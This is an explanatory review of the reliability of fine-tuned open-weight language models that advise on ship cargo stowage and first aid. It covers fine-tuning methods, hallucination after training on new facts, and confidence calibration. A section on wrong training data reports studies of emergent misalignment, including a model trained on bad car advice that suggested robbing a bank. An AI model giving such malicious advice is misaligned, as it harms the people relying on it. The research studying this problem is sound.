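# Reliability of fine-tuned open-weight language models that give advice in dangerous work

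## Fine-tuned advice models and the danger of a confident wrong answer

An advisory model is a language model that answers questions about what to do, leaving the person who asked to carry out the task. Companies and university groups build such models for dangerous work by downloading a general language model, training it further on a few thousand questions and answers from one field, and installing it on a phone, a laptop or a ship's computer, often where there is no internet connection. The intended users include ships' officers, farm workers and first-aiders. Whether they can rely on the advice depends on how often the model is wrong and whether its wrong answers look different from its right ones.

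Suppose an officer on a container ship asks a model whether dissolved acetylene, the gas that welders burn, may travel in the hold. In the hazardous-materials table of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2023), acetylene has stowage category D, which on a cargo ship means on deck only. Acetone, a flammable liquid in the same table, has category B, which lets a cargo ship carry it on deck or below. The International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code (IMDG Code), the worldwide rulebook, uses the same lettered categories. A model that confuses the two entries can reply, in a well-formed sentence, that acetylene may go under deck.

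Where cargo is stowed affects both how a fire starts and who can reach it. Carbon disulfide, another flammable liquid, has ignited on contact with steam pipes, according to NOAA's *Chemical Datasheet*, a US government reference. Current US rules in eCFR's *Carriage by Vessel* (2026) require cargo that needs protection from heat to be at least 2.4 metres from any ship structure liable to exceed 55 °C. The ship insurer Britannia P&I warns in *General Understanding of Dangerous Goods in Containers* (2026) that a container wrongly placed under deck, beside a heat source or out of firefighters' reach can make a manageable incident uncontrollable. The Swedish Club, also an insurer, points out in its guide to cargo fires that there is no fire service at sea, so the crew must cope alone.

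The IMDG Code, the rulebook for shipping dangerous goods by sea, also has gaps. In a cargo-hold fire on the container ship Maersk Honam, toxic smoke spread through the crew's accommodation. Singapore's Ministry of Transport found that the Code had not identified one chemical's decomposition hazard and had listed the chemical in Class 9, the class for miscellaneous goods. A model that reproduced the Code perfectly would have left the same hazard out of its advice to the crew.

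### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It calculates these probabilities using billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on a very large amount of general text. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machine and train it further. Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight model families.

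Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example questions paired with the answers the model should give. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the aim as maximising, over all examples,

Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t of the example answer, and P is the probability the model gives to that token after the question and the earlier part of the answer. Suppose the example answer is "On deck only". If the model, having reached "On deck", gives "or" a probability of 0.6 and "only" a probability of 0.2, the loss at that position is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. Training then nudges the weights so that "only" becomes likelier, and repeats this for every token of every answer.

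The training formula treats every example answer as a target, whether it is true or false. It also has no term for doubt, so if all the examples answer firmly, training makes firm answers more probable, and that habit can carry over to questions the examples never covered. In *MarineSparkLM-4B*, Chin (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model for marine engineering and then asked it about a person who appears nowhere in the training text. The model produced a fluent biography with an invented affiliation. Chin took this as a reminder that the training makes the model commit to concrete answers whether or not they are correct. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is consistent with the training formula.

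Adjusting every weight takes a great deal of memory, because the training software keeps several extra numbers for each weight it changes. Hu and colleagues got round this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, that is, rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix W fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with

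W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16. Training changes only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model begins as an exact copy of the base model (the model before domain training).

Low-rank adaptation trains r × (d + k) numbers for each matrix instead of d × k. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a rank of 8 and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix as typical, which means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4%. Chin, at rank 16, trained 33 million of roughly 4.06 billion parameters, or 0.81%. For GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, Hu and colleagues put the share as low as 0.01%. Although the share is small, the added product acts on everything that passes through the matrix, so an update learned from cargo questions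 is also applied when someone asks about a burn.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) further reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning by storing the fixed weights at 4 bits each instead of the usual 16 and training the thin matrices on top. This shrinks the weights of a 65-billion-parameter model from 130 gigabytes to about 33, so one graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory can fine-tune it. Smaller models need much less. Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026), in *HandsOnAid*, took 75 minutes on a 12-gigabyte card to turn Gemma 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, into a first-aid adviser. Chin's run on question-answer pairs took ten minutes on a single workstation. When training is this quick, most of the work is writing and checking the examples.

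Salvi and colleagues used examples from FirstAidQA, a collection of 5,550 question-answer pairs. The pairs are spread unevenly across topics, with 1,033 on bleeding and wounds and 148 on spinal injuries and moving a patient. The answers average 44 words. After training, the model's answers averaged 43 words, compared with 134 for the base model, so it had learned the length of the examples as well as their content.

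People seldom write thousands of such pairs by hand. Chin wrote 114 and trained on them alone, but the model memorised them: its loss on those pairs fell from 3.70 to 0.02 within 100 steps, while its loss on held-out questions rose from 2.45 to 3.89. Chin then had the base model generate 2,181 more pairs from passages of technical text. *Llamarine* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI models to write both the 56,257 questions and the answers for a navigation model. One question asks what to do when the radar disagrees with AIS, the system by which ships broadcast their position. When a language model writes the answers, its mistakes become training targets unless somebody catches them. *Navigation-GPT* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took more care over this, having experienced captains refine and validate the decisions in its 150,000 examples of three-ship encounters.

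### Why organisations run their own models

The most common argument for running a model locally is that the user may have no reliable connection. *Dynamic Decision Support Systems* (Bența, Orbán and Deselnicu, 2026) describes ships on ocean crossings, where satellite links are slow, expensive or interrupted and the crew must search thousands of pages of manuals in an emergency. *Pocket RAG* (Salvi and colleagues, 2026) presents a first-aid system for Android phones that addresses the same problem for first responders in disasters and remote areas. Salvi and colleagues argue that after an earthquake, on a boat or deep in a forest, the person holding the phone may be the only help a patient gets. Offline first-aid apps already exist, but they hold preloaded pages on fixed topics. A language model can take a question in the user's own words and fit its reply to a situation that no page covers.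 The hardware is adequate, since their model finished an answer in about 15 seconds on average on a Pixel 7 Pro phone in airplane mode.

Another reason to fine-tune a model is the shortage of expertise. Nguyen and colleagues note that experienced mariners are retiring while fewer young people go to sea, that crews work for months across language barriers, and that rules from overlapping jurisdictions change often. Ma and colleagues add that general models have trouble with the specialised sensors and rules of navigation. A model trained on the field's own material might supply some of the missing experience. With downloaded weights, an organisation can also write training examples in its workers' language and trade vocabulary, without waiting for a vendor to support them.

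Running a model locally protects the privacy of shipowners and clinics, because ship drawings, logs and patients' questions never leave the machine. It can also save money. Platt and Nayak (2025), in *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models*, used large models once, to turn 3.2 billion vessel-tracking records into 21,543 training pairs, and then answered queries with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. They put the cost at 1/261 of using the large models for every query, with 75% accuracy on their maritime tasks. The owner of a downloaded model also controls when it changes, whereas a provider can alter or withdraw a hosted one. Chin notes that shipyards and offshore operators with a single workstation can retrain their models as new documents arrive.

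This case is strong on need and feasibility but much weaker on reliability. Control also has a drawback, since a model that nobody retrains keeps giving outdated answers. The IMDG Code changes every two years. Under the amendment that became mandatory on 1 January 2026, lithium batteries installed in a cargo transport unit (entry UN 3536) must travel on deck, as Britannia P&I's *International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Amendment* (2025) reports. A model fine-tuned on an earlier edition would keep repeating the earlier rule, and nothing in its wording would show the date. Bența and colleagues, who want local models on ships, object to fine-tuning because it is resource-intensive and leaves the model's knowledge static. The objection about static knowledge still holds, although ten-minute training runs have weakened the one about resources.

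### Wrong answers, confident answers and missing steps

Hallucination usually means fluent output that is false or unsupported by the source it should draw on. A model produces a probable continuation whether or not its weights hold the relevant fact, so the same process produces correct replies and errors such as Chin's invented biography and the misplaced acetylene. Ma and colleagues list hallucination among the main obstacles to using language models in navigation.

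Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 90% confidence, about ninety are correct. The confidence can be a figure the model writes out or a probability that software computes from its tokens, but for most users it is the tone of the reply. If a model is right seven times in ten but sounds certain every time, its user cannot tell from the tone which answers are wrong.

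Developers have two common ways of limiting the damage. One is retrieval, which means searching a store of documents for relevant passages and giving them to the model with the question. In the shipboard design of Bența and colleagues, the search finds fifteen candidate passages in the ship's manuals and regulations, a second program narrows them to three, and the model must answer from those and cite source and page. When a rule changes, the crew can add the new document without retraining the model. The other is abstention, in which the model declines to answer, or refers the user to a person or a document, when it is likely to be wrong. Bența and colleagues instruct their model to reply "Data is insufficient" when the passages do not support an answer. They show a sample reply but report no error rate for this arrangement.

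Declining to answer can also fail the user. Salvi and colleagues designed their model for places where no ambulance is near, so their marking scheme gives at most two points out of five to an answer that only tells the user to call emergency services.

The lithium battery entry shows three ways an answer can fail. "Probably under deck, but check the current Code" is wrong, but it prompts the officer to check the rulebook and find the error. "Under deck", stated without doubt, is a confident wrong answer. It is equally false but gives the officer no reason to check, and people already tend to follow a machine's advice over their own evidence, which is called automation bias. "On deck" alone is true but inadequate, because the amended entry also requires protection from heat and a place clear of the living quarters.

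The usual safeguards don't catch the omission of a vital step. A reviewer who checks each statement finds nothing false, and a confidence measure may be justifiably high because everything in the answer is correct. In a first-aid example, Salvi and colleagues asked what to do when ten minutes of firm pressure had not slowed the bleeding from a forearm. The reference answer was a tourniquet, 5 to 7 centimetres above the wound. The fine-tuned model recommended another 10 to 20 minutes of pressure, then the same again, and never mentioned a tourniquet. More pressure is ordinary advice for a bleeding wound, but in this case the patient could die if it were used instead of a tourniquet.

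Retrieval can cause omissions too. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) evaluated a maternal-health assistant that runs on a phone, comparing 74 pairs of answers with and without local passages. The passages improved eleven answers and made four identifiably worse, in some cases because the retrieved material replaced the care action the question called for.

### When unchecked advice is worth acting on

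A simple calculation shows how good an answer must be before someone should act on it without looking further. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, L the loss if the user acts on a wrong one, and C the cost of checking. Assume for now that a check always reveals the right answer. Acting at once then costs (1 − p) × L on average, and checking costs C. Skipping the check pays only if

(1 − p) × L < C, which is the same as p > 1 − C/L.

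Suppose a misplaced container causes a loss of 5,000 and looking up the entry costs 5, in any currency. Then C/L is 0.001 and p must exceed 99.9%. Unchecked use of a model that is right 95% of the time would lose an average of 250 per question, compared with 5 for the check. At the 75% that Platt and Nayak report for their own tasks, skipping the check would save money only where a mistake costs less than four checks. That may be true of a first sorting of routine traffic reports, but it is not true of flammable cargo.

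The p in this rule is specific to each question, so a model's average score can mislead in either direction. A model that is right 95% of the time overall might be right 99.95% of the time on common cargoes and 60% of the time on rare ones. If it sounded less confident about rare cargoes, the officer could act on its answers about common cargoes and look up the rest. If it sounds equally confident about both, the officer has only the 95% average to go on, which is too low to act on any answer without checking it.

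Urgency raises C, because spending ten minutes with a manual matters little while a ship is in port but may be fatal to a bleeding patient. If C rises to 500 while L stays at 5,000, the threshold drops to 90%, so an answer too doubtful to follow in the cargo office can be worth following at the roadside. This is the strongest argument for offline advisers, though emergencies usually raise L as well, which pushes the threshold back up.

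Isolation increases both the loss from a wrong answer and the burden of checking. A fire does more harm when there is no fire service to call, and a check takes longer, if it is possible at all, when no colleague or network is at hand. The greater loss raises the threshold and the greater burden lowers it, so the net effect depends on the task. For an officer far out at sea with the Code on the shelf, the burden of a check is still only 5, and if isolation has raised the loss to 50,000, the threshold rises to 99.99%. If the burden of a check is also higher, at 500, the threshold is 99%.

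Irreversible harm raises L because no later correction can reduce it. A planner can fix a wrong line in a draft stowage plan without any loss until loading begins, but once the ship has sailed, nobody can move a misplaced container that has others stacked above it. The formula p > 1 − C/L also relies on averages, so it treats one loss of 5,000 as equal to a thousand losses of 5. That is reasonable for a company with many voyages but makes no sense for the person who is injured, so the formula gives only a bare minimum for p where someone could die.

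A check that catches only a share s of the errors reduces the expected loss by s × (1 − p) × L, and s is small when the user relies on an outdated copy of the Code or a tired colleague. Sometimes the user can lower L without first settling the question. An officer unsure whether a cargo falls under category B or D can plan to stow it on deck, which both categories allow on a cargo ship, and look up the entry before loading.

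The rule doesn't help when the advice can't be checked. The model should then be compared with what the person would have done unaided. Suppose an untrained bystander would choose the right action four times in ten and a trained first-aider nine times in ten. If both followed a model that is right seven times in ten, the bystander would do better and the first-aider would do worse.

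## Experiments on fine-tuning data and factual errors

Whether fine-tuning makes a model more accurate depends partly on whether the base model could already answer the questions in the training examples. By 2023 several researchers suspected that training a model to state facts it had not already learned would teach it to make facts up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in a controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, and much of the later work builds on their design.

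### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

Gekhman and colleagues treated a fact as known if the model could produce it when asked. They put each question to the model with ten different prompts, each of which began with four solved questions of the same kind. For each prompt they collected one greedy answer, for which the model always takes the likeliest next token, and 16 sampled answers, for which the software picks tokens partly at random. The resulting 170 answers placed the question in one of four groups:

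- *Highly Known*: every greedy answer is right.
- *Maybe Known*: some greedy answers are right. Asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model gave Punta Gorda (correct) after some prompts and Belmopan after others.
- *Weakly Known*: no greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is.
- *Unknown*: all 170 answers are wrong.

The model was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model whose weights are not public. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset based on Wikidata that covers facts such as where a place is or whom someone married. About a third of the 81,700 training questions were Unknown. Every training set had 6,142 examples, and in the main experiment only the share of Unknown ones changed. Training and test questions shared no names or answers, so the model could not learn a test answer during fine-tuning. A lower test score therefore meant that the model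 had become worse at stating facts it had learned before fine-tuning.

The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than known ones, so the damage depended on how long training lasted. With early stopping, the developer tests the model on separate questions after each epoch (one pass through the training examples) and keeps the version that scores best. The best score came after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. At that point, removing the Unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to the score. After 50 epochs the model had learned every example, and the more of them were Unknown, the lower it scored.

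The researchers also trained on each group separately. The percentages below are correct answers.

| Training examples | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly Known test questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly Known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe Known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly Known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

In the bottom row, the model trained on Unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of the Highly Known test questions with early stopping, but 55.8% after 50 epochs. Nothing in its training had contradicted those facts. Training on Maybe Known facts gave the best results overall and made the model more consistent on facts it had previously recalled only some of the time.

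Gekhman and colleagues then fitted a straight-line formula to the test accuracy after each epoch, across all the mixtures:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for Unknown examples. If Unknown examples make up a tenth of the set, learning them all lowers accuracy by 0.83 of a percentage point. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, and the claim that hallucination rises linearly with the new facts a model learns is based on this fit. On seven kinds of fact absent from the training set, such as who founded a company, the effects had the same signs but were less than half as large, so learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at naming founders.

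Early stopping avoids most of this damage, but only because it ends training before the model has learned most of the new facts. It therefore suits a developer who wants to teach a style of answering, but not one who wants to teach the model this year's stowage rules. A developer teaching new rules also has to check the model on old facts as well as new ones, because accuracy on the new rules could keep rising while the model loses older knowledge.

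Another remedy is to keep the Unknown questions but change their training answers to "I don't know". The researchers tried this on a training set that was half Unknown. With the original answers and early stopping, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. With the changed answers, it attempted 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per hundred questions, correct answers fell from 43 to about 36 and wrong answers from 57 to about 22, while the model declined about 41. This is worthwhile wherever a false answer does much more harm than no answer. The change also made longer training safer, since accuracy on attempted questions was still 61.8% after 50 epochs.

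### How new facts damage old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on the open-weight models Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They trained the models on 8,000 Highly Known and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested them on other Highly Known facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93% within two epochs, then fell to 78% as the model learned the Unknown facts. Without the Unknown facts in training, accuracy ended at 95.8%. The larger models followed the same pattern.

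LoRA leaves the original weights fixed but does not prevent the loss. When Kaplan and colleagues tried LoRA at several ranks, along with other ways of restraining the weights, final accuracy on old facts stayed between 78% and 84%. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) saw some forgetting with LoRA at rank 64, even though they trained only on Maybe Known facts. Of 34,426 facts that Qwen2-7B had recalled reliably, 3,192 dropped to Weakly Known or Unknown, compared with 381 of 34,739 for Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning did not cause all of these drops, because some facts change group whenever the test is repeated. Still, the gap between the two models suggests that the choice of base model matters.

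Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the forgetting. The model might pick up a general habit of answering without grounds, it might run out of room for facts, or new facts might interfere with old ones stored in a similar way. They invented places and taught the model which country each one was in. Some had city-like names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, city-like names cut accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while codes cut it by no more than 4. A habit of groundless answering or a shortage of room should have done similar damage with either kind of name. With 10,000 facts, replacing parts of the city-like names with code reduced the loss from 10.3 points to 7.2, then 3.8, and then 2.1 for pure codes.

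Their mathematical account treats the model as a memory that links a vector for each subject (its key) to a vector for each answer. Training on one new fact changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the size of the training step, u_y and u_a are the vectors for answer y and for the new answer, and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the keys of the new and old subjects overlap. Training the model to answer that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two names have similar keys. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once the score of "Greece" exceeds that of "Italy", so it first forgets facts whose correct answer scored only slightly higher than the new one. This account correctly predicts which names cause more forgetting,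 but not how much.

This result would be a problem if it carried over to dangerous goods, because cargo lists contain many similar names with different stowage rules, such as acetone and acetylene. No model in these experiments was trained on such a list, so the risk is an inference from the results for place names.

The same researchers reduced this loss of accuracy with self-distillation. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and kept a frozen copy. They then trained the model on all the data, adding a penalty when its probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model learned nearly as many new facts as before, and accuracy on old ones fell by about 2 points instead of 15. They also tried updating only the attention layers, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. This kept accuracy on old facts at 93.1%, but the model learned only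 1% of the new ones, so the method has little use beyond teaching a format.

Accuracy fell less with more ordinary training data. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 general instructions and answers, its accuracy on old facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. With self-distillation, it rose to 85.2%. General instructions probably contain fewer new facts than a set deliberately made half Unknown. The share of new facts in a training set for dangerous work could be anywhere between the two, depending on how much of the field's material the base model has already learned.

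In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied the order in which a model gains new knowledge and loses old knowledge during fine-tuning. They trained a very small model, with 44 million parameters, on biographies of 64,000 invented people and then fine-tuned it on new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Replay, which mixes some of the old biographies into the new training data, reduced the final loss but did not stop the initial collapse. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in the original training data caused no such collapse and raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

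In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, old facts survived until the model began to absorb new ones. If early collapse were the rule, early stopping would offer little protection. For models of practical size, however, the evidence better supports a later decline. PaLM 2-S retained 95.6% of its most firmly established facts at early stopping even when every training example was Unknown, and the Qwen and Llama models also declined late. Zucchet and colleagues' model was far smaller than any of these. It began making confident predictions about people absent from its training data at the same point in training at which it began to learn real facts, although its confidence was lower than for people in the data.

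### Which new facts do the most harm

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, examined whether it matters how new facts are spread across a training set. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of these people and left the other 1,000 out, as unknown people. They then fine-tuned one model on known people only. For four other models, all the fine-tuning examples for one type of fact, such as birth years, came from unknown people.

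Accuracy on the affected type fell by more than half, from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years and from 44.2% to 17.9% for universities, although all the test questions were about people the model had already learned about. Accuracy on the other three types hardly changed. On unrelated Wikidata questions, it fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

Part of the fall in accuracy on the affected type may have the simpler cause that the fine-tuning data no longer contained any known examples of that type. Gekhman and colleagues showed that known examples help a model recall facts of their own type. This does not explain the fall on the Wikidata questions, and the result for a user is the same whatever the cause.

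Larger models did no better. After one epoch of training, Qwen3-8B lost 81% of its accuracy on the affected type and Qwen2.5-32B lost 74%, compared with 52% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Stopping training early therefore gives little protection when every example of a type is new to the model.

Dang and colleagues next varied the share of unknown examples within one type. When known examples of the type remained in the training set, accuracy declined slowly until unknown examples dominated. When the researchers removed the known examples, a few unknown ones caused severe errors. Suppose a shipping company adds thirty examples about a newly regulated battery to a training set of several thousand. They are a tiny share of the data, but they form a wholly unknown type if the base model knows nothing about such batteries. On this evidence, the company should also include battery questions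 that the base model can already answer.

The harm extended to questions that need a reasoning step. Training on unknown people cut accuracy from 67.7% to 9.1% on a task that asked for the year of the tenth anniversary of a person's death. Accuracy fell less, from 91.4% to 84.9%, on a task that asked which of two people died first, but a guess there is right half the time. Errors spread mainly between questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on a test question worded like the harmed task but with a different meaning, and by 6.7% on one with the same meaning in different words. "May this go under deck?" can be asked in the same words about every cargo in the Code, so errors learned from one group of cargoes could spread to others.

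The researchers also found a simple remedy. They trained a model on unknown facts first and known facts last, with the known facts making up a fifth of all the training data. Its accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and was higher than that of a model trained on the same examples in shuffled order. This may help explain why replay worked only partly for Zucchet and colleagues, who mixed the old biographies in throughout training. The test questions covered facts the model knew before fine-tuning, so the improvement doesn't show whether the model retains the new facts after the last stage of training.

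The two groups disagree about where in the network the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues found that models trained on unknown facts gave less attention to the person's name in the question, and that holding the attention layers' output steady during training reduced the errors. Zucchet and colleagues found attention almost unchanged and attributed the damage to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and appear to store many of the facts. A freezing experiment by Kaplan and colleagues supports the second explanation, since training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model. Both findings could still be right, because attention depends on the output of earlier feed-forward layers.

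### From trivia to working documents

Nearly all of these results come from questions with a short, fixed answer, such as a city or a year, which a program marks right if it matches the reference. Such questions keep the experiments well controlled, but they are also the main limit on the results as evidence about advice. Advice on a cargo fire or a bleeding arm has several steps, often with conditions and an order, and a test of one-word answers can't detect a missing tourniquet or a step in the wrong place. The sorting method has the same limit, because it needs a short reference answer to compare with each of the 170 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues said that their advice to filter out Unknown examples still needed testing on longer answers.

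Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, edited the training answers to keep only claims that the base model could consistently recall. On Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, this reduced factual errors on two tests, WildHalu and Biography, and left general abilities largely intact. It also improved the models' refusals on a set of unanswerable questions.

Removing new facts from the fine-tuning examples prevents errors, but it also means those facts aren't taught. If an organisation fine-tunes a model because the base model lacks the organisation's rules, it would have to delete those rules from the examples and supply them another way, such as through retrieval. Training on facts already in the base model can also make the model overconfident.

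In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal, S and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment closer to what an organisation would do. They used QLoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model from Meta, on 1,260 question-answer pairs about a software library called Lamini. They chose Lamini because the base model had probably never seen its function names. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the reference answers and marked 18.36% wrong, 43.88% correct, and 37.75% correct with unneeded detail. The model's answers averaged 86.1 words, compared with 47.6 for the reference answers.

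The paper reports the error rate to two decimal places, which overstates its precision. The percentages match 18, 43 and 37 answers out of 98, although the paper describes a test set of 140 questions. With 98 answers, the true rate could be from about 12% to 27% by chance alone. Answers that only partly matched the reference also counted as wrong, and the grader was a language model. The questions were easy in one respect, because most of them closely resembled a training question. The researchers did not run the untuned model on the same test, so the 18% error rate does not show whether fine-tuning reduced or increased errors. A newer base model might do better.

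Their harder tests reveal more about what the model learned. They picked 39 function and parameter names from the library and asked the model to describe each one. Its descriptions passed for 20 of the 23 names whose purpose is easy to guess, such as "add_data", but for only 3 of the 16 less obvious ones. They then described a task and asked which function performs it. The model named the right one for 9 of the 20 guessable functions still in the test and for none of the other 3. When they offered the right name alongside four similar invented ones, it chose correctly once in nine tries. The model had apparently learned to talk about the library in general but guessed what each function did from its name.

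Guessing this way would fail on a dangerous-goods list, where a chemical's name doesn't reveal its stowage category. In one failure, the model was asked whether Lamini could handle audio and video. It answered that Lamini could handle both effectively and gave a plausible explanation, but the reference answer said that video might need other software because Lamini was not designed for it.

### Wrong answers in the training data

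The experiments so far trained models on true statements, but real training sets can also contain false ones. The most direct effect of a false example is that the model repeats it. Researchers have also found a less obvious effect, called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow field gives harmful answers in unrelated fields.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, including health and car maintenance, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and tested them with 44 prompts, most of them unrelated to the training field. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted something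 illegal or unethical. Only the models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. One model, trained only on bad car-maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because a reviewer is less likely to catch subtle errors.

Every answer in those training sets was wrong. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) varied the share of correct answers from 10% to 90%, fine-tuning GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in health, law, finance and coding. Models trained on health, law or finance behaved noticeably worse outside that field only when more than 75% of the examples were wrong. Training on coding did not change behaviour outside coding. Performance within health, law and finance rose steeply as the correct share went from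 10% to 25%, then levelled off.

The 75% figure is not a safe limit for an advice model because it concerns malicious answers to unrelated questions. A model could pass that test perfectly and still recommend storing acetylene below deck because a few training examples did. The paper's claims about smaller shares of wrong data contradict each other. According to the abstract, 10% to 25% wrong examples badly damage performance within the field, but the results section describes the effect as insignificant, and the discussion describes a tenfold rise in dangerous answers. The researchers also used GPT-4o without fine-tuning as their "100% correct" comparison, so their results cannot separate the effect of wrong examples from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Language models marked the answers, and each field had only 100 test questions.

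The percentage of errors in a training set may also be a poor measure of their effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated how much each bad example contributed to misalignment, then trained models on selected portions of the bad data. One selection of 5% led to misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while another of the same size led to only 20%. Two training sets with the same number of errors can therefore produce very different models, and a quick sample to estimate the error rate could miss the examples that contribute most to misalignment. Because both selections came from wholly bad data, the result does not show that a mostly sound training set fails once 5% of it is wrong.

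The damage is at least partly reversible. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model with a few hundred harmless examples. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared ways of repairing the data before fine-tuning, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. Epifano selected a quarter of the bad examples and either deleted them or replaced each with a correct answer to the same question. Replacement reduced misalignment more than deletion. Rewording the bad advice without correcting it had no clear benefit, so the improvement seems to come from the correct content. For a model already trained on the bad advice, a short round of training on corrections worked better than the same amount of ordinary chat, and corrections to other medical questions worked about as well as corrections to the original ones. Epifano measured broad misalignment, not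 the accuracy of the medical advice. But a developer who finds a false stowage answer has a further reason to correct it, because deleting the example would leave the model with nothing to learn about that cargo.

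## Experiments on confidence after fine-tuning

The experiments on training data counted wrong answers but did not measure the model's confidence in them. Other researchers have studied confidence, and their findings vary more, partly because they measure it in different ways.

### How researchers measure confidence

The measure of confidence that needs the least computation uses the token probabilities the model already computes. In a multiple-choice test, the confidence is the probability of the token that names the chosen option, such as "B". For a longer answer, software has to combine the probabilities of many tokens. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities of all L tokens and takes the L-th root. Suppose a reply about acetylene has ten tokens. The model gives nine of them a probability of 0.98 but gives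 only 0.3 to the other, which is "under" when it should be "on". The geometric mean is still 0.87, so an average over a long answer can be high even when the model gives a low probability to the one word that matters.

Measuring agreement among samples takes more computing because the software asks the same question several times and compares the answers. If the model recommends storing acetylene on deck in nine of ten answers, the confidence is 90%. This measure misses any mistake the model makes every time. According to *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), agreement among answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini overstated their accuracy.

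Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is, either as a percentage or in words such as "somewhat high". Without special training, the model's stated confidence is almost unrelated to its accuracy. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between the two, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A related method, P(True), shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct and takes the probability of the token "true". Most users can judge confidence only from the tone of the reply, so experiments that use these measures apply to them only indirectly.

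The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence, usually ten groups that each span 10 percentage points, and computes

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

where N is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in group m, accₘ is the share of that group that is right, and confₘ is the group's average confidence. Suppose a model answers 200 questions about cargo. It gives 100 answers at 95% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap is 0.25 in the first group and 0 in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.125, or 12.5%. An officer who acted without checking on every answer above 90% would follow 30 wrong ones.

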